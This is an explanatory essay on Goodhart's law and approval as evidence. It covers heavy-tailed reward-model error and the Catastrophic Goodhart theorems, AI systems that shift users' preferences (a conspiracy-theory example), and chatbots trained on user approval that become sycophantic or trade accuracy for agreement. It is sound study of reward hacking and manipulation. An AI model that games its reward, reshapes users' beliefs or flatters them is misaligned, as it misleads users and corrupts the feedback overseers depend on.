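The rule about producers gives the wrong advice in Elm and Fir. An outsider who follows it would ignore approval in Elm, where approval is excellent evidence as long as the inspectors are competent, and the rule gives no reason to discount approval in Fir, where it is worthless as evidence. The counterfactual rule gives the right advice in both cases but the wrong advice in Hazel if the outsider knows that the store has stayed locked.

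Williams's question about the believers works better than either. In Elm, people who learned the whole story would still approve, though they would now rely on the inspectors instead of the lessons. In Fir, they would lose their reason for approving when they heard about the mineral. In Hazel, they would find that they had judged the settlement by living in it, and would have no reason to change their minds. But an outsider who has only the survey can't answer his question, because she doesn't know how the approval arose.

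Even though people's approval in Elm is good evidence, Williams might still object that the planner exercises power over their minds. He valued freedom from the unrecognised power of others, and the inspectors don't give people that. An outsider can share this objection and still learn from the survey that Elm is good in other respects.

The rule about producers is often easier to apply in practice. A historian can learn from the archives who paid for the schoolbooks, but will find it harder to work out what people would have thought if the courts had been corrupt. If the outsider discovers that a planner produced the approval and stood to gain from it, she has good reason to investigate what would have happened otherwise. If she finds that no one produced it, she should still have the spring water tested in case it caused the approval.

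## How strong optimization for approval affects its link with merits

A planner choosing among many designs for a settlement can try each on a small scale, measure how strongly people approve, and build the one with the highest score. An outsider who hears that score may expect the settlement to be exceptionally good, because approval usually rises with merits. Whether she is right depends on what else can raise approval, and by how much.

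### Merits plus error

Suppose that approval is a number, and that it is the sum of merits and an error:

*A* = *V* + *X*

*A* is how strongly a settlement's inhabitants approve of it, *V* is its merits, and *X* is everything else that affects approval, including manipulation. The average settlement has a *V* of 0, so a settlement with negative *V* is worse than average.

Suppose merits and error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0, and that merits have variance 1 and error has variance 9. Approval, their sum, then has variance 10, and merits account for a tenth of it. Because the distributions are normal, the outsider should attribute the same share of any approval she sees to merits. If approval is 6, expected merits are 6 × 1/(1 + 9), or 0.6, and the other 5.4 points are, on average, error. Only about 3 per cent of settlements win approval of 6 or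 more, but about 27 per cent have merits of 0.6 or more. Expected merits still rise with approval without limit, and would be 1.2 if approval were 12.

Suppose instead that the error is 0, except for a 1 per cent chance that it is 100. For example, one planner in a hundred might find a drug that makes people ecstatic wherever they live. Merits above 50 are practically impossible, so approval above 50 means that the planner found the drug. Because the drug works equally well in good and bad settlements, expected merits go back to about 0, where they were before the survey.

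| Approval is above | Expected merits with normal error | Expected merits with a rare, huge error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 5.02 | 0.00 |
| 103 | 10.31 | 3.28 |

With normal error, expected merits rise steadily with approval, although approval above 50 would practically never occur. With the rare error, approval is at first a much better guide to merits, since 99 settlements in 100 have no error. It becomes a poor guide at around 4, because hardly any settlement can reach 4 on its merits, so nearly all settlements with approval that high are drugged. It improves again above 100, where even a drugged settlement needs some merits to score that high. An outsider who learned that approval was exactly 102 could also subtract the drug's 100 points, as she could with the habit of loyalty.

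### Light and heavy tails

The two errors differ in their tails, meaning how probable very large values are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if, for every positive number *s*, e^(*sx*) × P(*X* > *x*) grows without limit as *x* increases. This means the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. A tail is light if it falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential.

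For a normal error with variance 1, a value above 10 is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than a value above 5. For a heavy-tailed error that follows the "power law" P(*X* > *x*) = 1/*x*³, it is only eight times rarer. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

Strictly, the error in the drug example has a light tail, because it never exceeds 100. The errors that Kwa and colleagues study are also bounded, because their computer models can only read texts of limited length. They treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and closely fit a heavy-tailed distribution.

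### Two theorems about very high approval

Kwa and colleagues study how expected merits change as someone demands higher and higher approval. Two of their theorems give the answer when merits and error are independent and merits have a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error and adds two assumptions:

1. The error is subexponential. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two independent draws of it, P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*)/P(*X* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
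2. Merits have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows.

Under these assumptions, the expected merits of settlements whose approval is at least *t* approach the average merits of all settlements as *t* grows, so in the limit, selecting for high approval is no better than picking a settlement at random.

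Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. It assumes that P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 and that merits have no upper limit. Expected merits then grow without limit as *t* increases.

Likelihood ratios show why the results are so different. In a settlement with merits *v*, approval exceeds *t* only if the error *X* exceeds *t* − *v*. To compare a settlement with merits of 1 to one with merits of 0, the outsider therefore needs the ratio P(*X* > *t* − 1)/P(*X* > *t*). With the power law 1/*x*³, this ratio is 1.37 when *t* is 10 and 1.03 when *t* is 100, so as *t* rises, the outsider learns less and less about merits from approval above *t*, approaching nothing. With normal error of variance 9, the ratio rises from about 2 when *t* is 6 to about 27 when *t* is 30. Exponential error has a light tail too, but its ratio stays the same however high *t* is, so Theorem 6 doesn't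 cover it.

To prove Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues also have to show that merits seldom reach the threshold by themselves. They choose a quantity *h* that grows slowly with *t*, and divide the possible merits into four ranges:

- Below −*h*, the settlement is dreadful and the error has to exceed *t* + *h*. Both are improbable.
- Between −*h* and *h*, the error supplies nearly all the approval. Its tail is so flat that slightly better settlements gain almost no advantage.
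- Between *h* and *t* − *h*, merits and error both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
- Above *t* − *h*, merits do nearly all the work. This is rare because merits have the lighter tail.

Nearly all the probability therefore ends up in the second range, where merits are distributed almost as they were before anyone looked at approval.

Theorem 6 works in the opposite way. For any level of merits, however high, a settlement below it needs more error to pass the threshold than one a full point above that level. As the threshold rises, the extra error eventually becomes so unlikely that almost every settlement that passes is above that level.

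### When the error depends on merits

Light tails aren't enough without independence. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, merits are normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when merits lie between −1 and 1, and exactly 0 otherwise. Perhaps people in very good or very bad settlements see their situation clearly, while people in middling ones are open to persuasion.

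The error here has light tails and averages zero at every level of merits, but approval above 10 still almost always comes from a middling settlement. The chance of reaching it through a large error is about one in two million, while the chance of merits above 10 is less than one in 10²². Kwa and colleagues state that expected merits approach 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling settlements need slightly less error to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since expected merits never rise above a middling level, whereas they would grow without limit if the error were independent of merits.

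A planner would usually create a worse kind of dependence, by working hardest on people's opinions where life is bad. If *c* is the covariance between merits and error in the first normal example, expected merits are approval × (1 + *c*)/(10 + 2*c*). The covariance is negative if errors tend to be larger where merits are lower. When *c* is 0, approval of 6 gives expected merits of 0.6, as before. When *c* is −1, expected merits are 0 whatever the approval, so approval is no evidence of merits. When *c* is −2, approval of 6 gives expected merits of −1, and the more warmly people approve, the worse the outsider should expect their settlement to be, even though every distribution is normal.

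### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues wrote about language models. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the first model to score highly. The score is roughly a forecast of approval. Developers also penalize the model for moving far from its original behaviour, to try to limit the damage from errors in the score. If those errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. The model can then raise its average score without limit by giving a tiny probability to answers whose scores are far too high, while barely changing its overall behaviour.

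In 2024 they looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They gave both models 30,000 random strings of text, and also gave the larger one 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores for random strings, which were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings reached only 2.24, compared with the chatbot's usual score of 0.33. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, though their search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

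Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that training too hard against small reward models made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this happened because the reward models' errors were not independent of the answers' quality, since whatever earns an undeserved score may also be bad in itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree with earlier work that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They artificially made the scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, then trained a small model on them with the usual penalty. Its scores from a stronger reward model, not used in training, rose at first and then fell much lower. A penalty that was harsher on rare but extreme departures from the original behaviour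 largely prevented this fall. They also found heavier tails when a model learned to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tails of the scores for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because their scores have a maximum and "heavy" means that many answers come close to it. They also tested picking the highest-scoring of several answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Adding candidates improved accuracy at first, but as their number grew towards 1,024, accuracy typically fell while the score kept rising.

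The tail of the error distribution can therefore look light in ordinary use but become heavier once someone searches for whatever raises the score. Similarly, an outsider who has checked surveys against conditions in a hundred unplanned settlements knows how large the surveys' errors usually are, but not how large an error a determined planner could find.

### Benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

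The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalize this with the same additive model. They ask whether the measured score and the true goal are still correlated among the options with the highest scores.

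Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define the forms mainly by what happens to the goal itself. In the terms used here, the definitions are:

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (not a separate form) | The correlation falls to zero, but expected merits still rise to their maximum |
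| Weak | The correlation is near zero | Expected merits stay below some level short of their maximum |
| Strong | The correlation is negative | Expected merits fall to their minimum |

The first normal example is benign because expected merits keep rising with approval, even though differences in approval become a weaker guide to differences in merits among settlements with very high approval. If merits are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the law is weak. Expected merits stop rising once approval passes a certain threshold, and further selection neither raises nor lowers them.

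Power-law errors can make the correlation negative. Suppose the error *X* has P(*X* > *x*) = 1/*x*³ for *x* ≥ 1. Errors above a given level then exceed it by half that level on average. Suppose also that the outsider considers only settlements with approval above 11. A settlement with merits of 1 must have an error above 10, so its approval averages 11 + 5 = 16. One with merits of 0 must have an error above 11, so its approval averages 11 + 5.5 = 16.5. Among the settlements considered, the worse ones therefore have higher approval on average.

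The outsider's confidence changes in the same way. Suppose half of all settlements are good, with merits of 1, and the other half are not, with merits of 0. The table shows what she should conclude from an exact approval score.

| Approval | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the settlement is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.44 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

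If she first hears that approval is at least 5 and guesses that it is about 5, then learns that it is 100, she should become less confident, because the additional approval is evidence of lower merits. But her confidence is still above the 0.50 she started with at all these scores, so approval of 100 is not a reason to think worse of the settlement than she would have without a survey. With independent errors of this kind, very high approval eventually provides almost no evidence about merits. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, this is only the weak form of Goodhart's law.

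In their own strong example, the error depends on merits. Merits are never negative and average 1, and the error tends to be larger when merits are lower. In one version, expected merits fall from 1 to about 0.0025 among settlements with approval above 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which merits have no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of merits, but its tail is thickest where merits are lowest. As the approval threshold rises, expected merits fall without limit.

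An ordinary correlation between approval and merits doesn't rule any of this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. Under this rule, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent of options may do harm even if the correlation across all options is 0.9. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and so need to limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI systems. The drug example supports the first claim, since someone who checked 50 settlements would have a 60 per cent chance of finding no errors, and so of concluding that approval measures merits perfectly. Maier and colleagues also think the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimization. The theorems don't establish this, because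 which form they predict depends on the tails and the kind of dependence.

### Systems that change the people who judge them

The planner's methods so far have added points to approval, but she can also change what people approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model AI systems that do this. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, to include a person's cognitive state. This state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

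In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob naturally hates conspiracy theories, so the first showing scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions at the time of each showing, its total returns to zero at the second step and becomes positive at the third. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore always convert him. Scoring everything by Bob's final opinion is worse, because converting him then scores higher than doing nothing even over a single step.

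Carroll and colleagues show that one obvious remedy, judging the system only by the preferences Bob had at the start, can cause "reward lock-in". If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he happens to stop believing in conspiracies, the system will push him back, against what he now wants. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he may simply repeat the preferences the system has locked in. The remedy can also change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system judged by his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

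Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead gets the most reward from clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one permits only policies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system does nothing.

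They add that nobody can tell from the numbers alone which influence is objectionable. The same rewards could describe a change that most people would welcome if the story were different. The outsider's question is easier because she assumes a standard of merit that doesn't depend on Bob's opinions. But she can't infer that standard from his ratings either, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, what she learns from his 100 points per dose is that the conversion worked.

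A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang connects this kind of influence with Goodhart's law. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. Its designers test 100,000 versions on a model of the user that is accurate except that it underestimates how easily his tastes drift. The test score and the true score have a correlation of 0.8 across all the versions. But the version with the best test score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best true score of any version is 56,539.

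### Training an AI system for users' approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on its users' approval, measured by "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. About one message in a thousand receives one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a Love Reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love Reactions among real users.

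They then trained three versions of a new model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, with both scores learned from expert annotators' judgments. The weight on predicted love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on predicted love | Change in Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
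|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up 9.7 per cent | fell slightly | fell |
| 0.3 | up 28 per cent | fell further | fell by a similar amount |

The percentages are relative, so if one message in a thousand received a heart before, about 1.3 in a thousand did with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the developers optimized harder for predicted love, the model also learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts whether or not the answer was useful.

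The developers had found that love and helpfulness generally went together. Yet the most loved version had the lowest helpfulness score, as Goodhart's law would predict. Han and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that effort spent on raising one score leaves less for the others. Three versions are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the helpfulness score is only a model's prediction of what annotators would say. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the more worrying possibility, in which training on a reward that seemed to predict acceptable answers makes truly acceptable answers rarer.

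In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with accuracy more directly, though they varied one model's instructions instead of training it for approval. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, another to be mildly agreeable and a third to be strongly agreeable, and gave a baseline no instructions. On a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly agreeable version 8.7 per cent.

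They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three political topics with one of the versions, and another 198 to get advice from one on two emails they had drafted. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the baseline and the strongly agreeable version did not differ significantly, though the two were 51 percentage points apart on the truthfulness test. These ratings would mislead anyone who used them to find the most accurate version. They may be a better guide to how useful the versions were for the emails, since Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.
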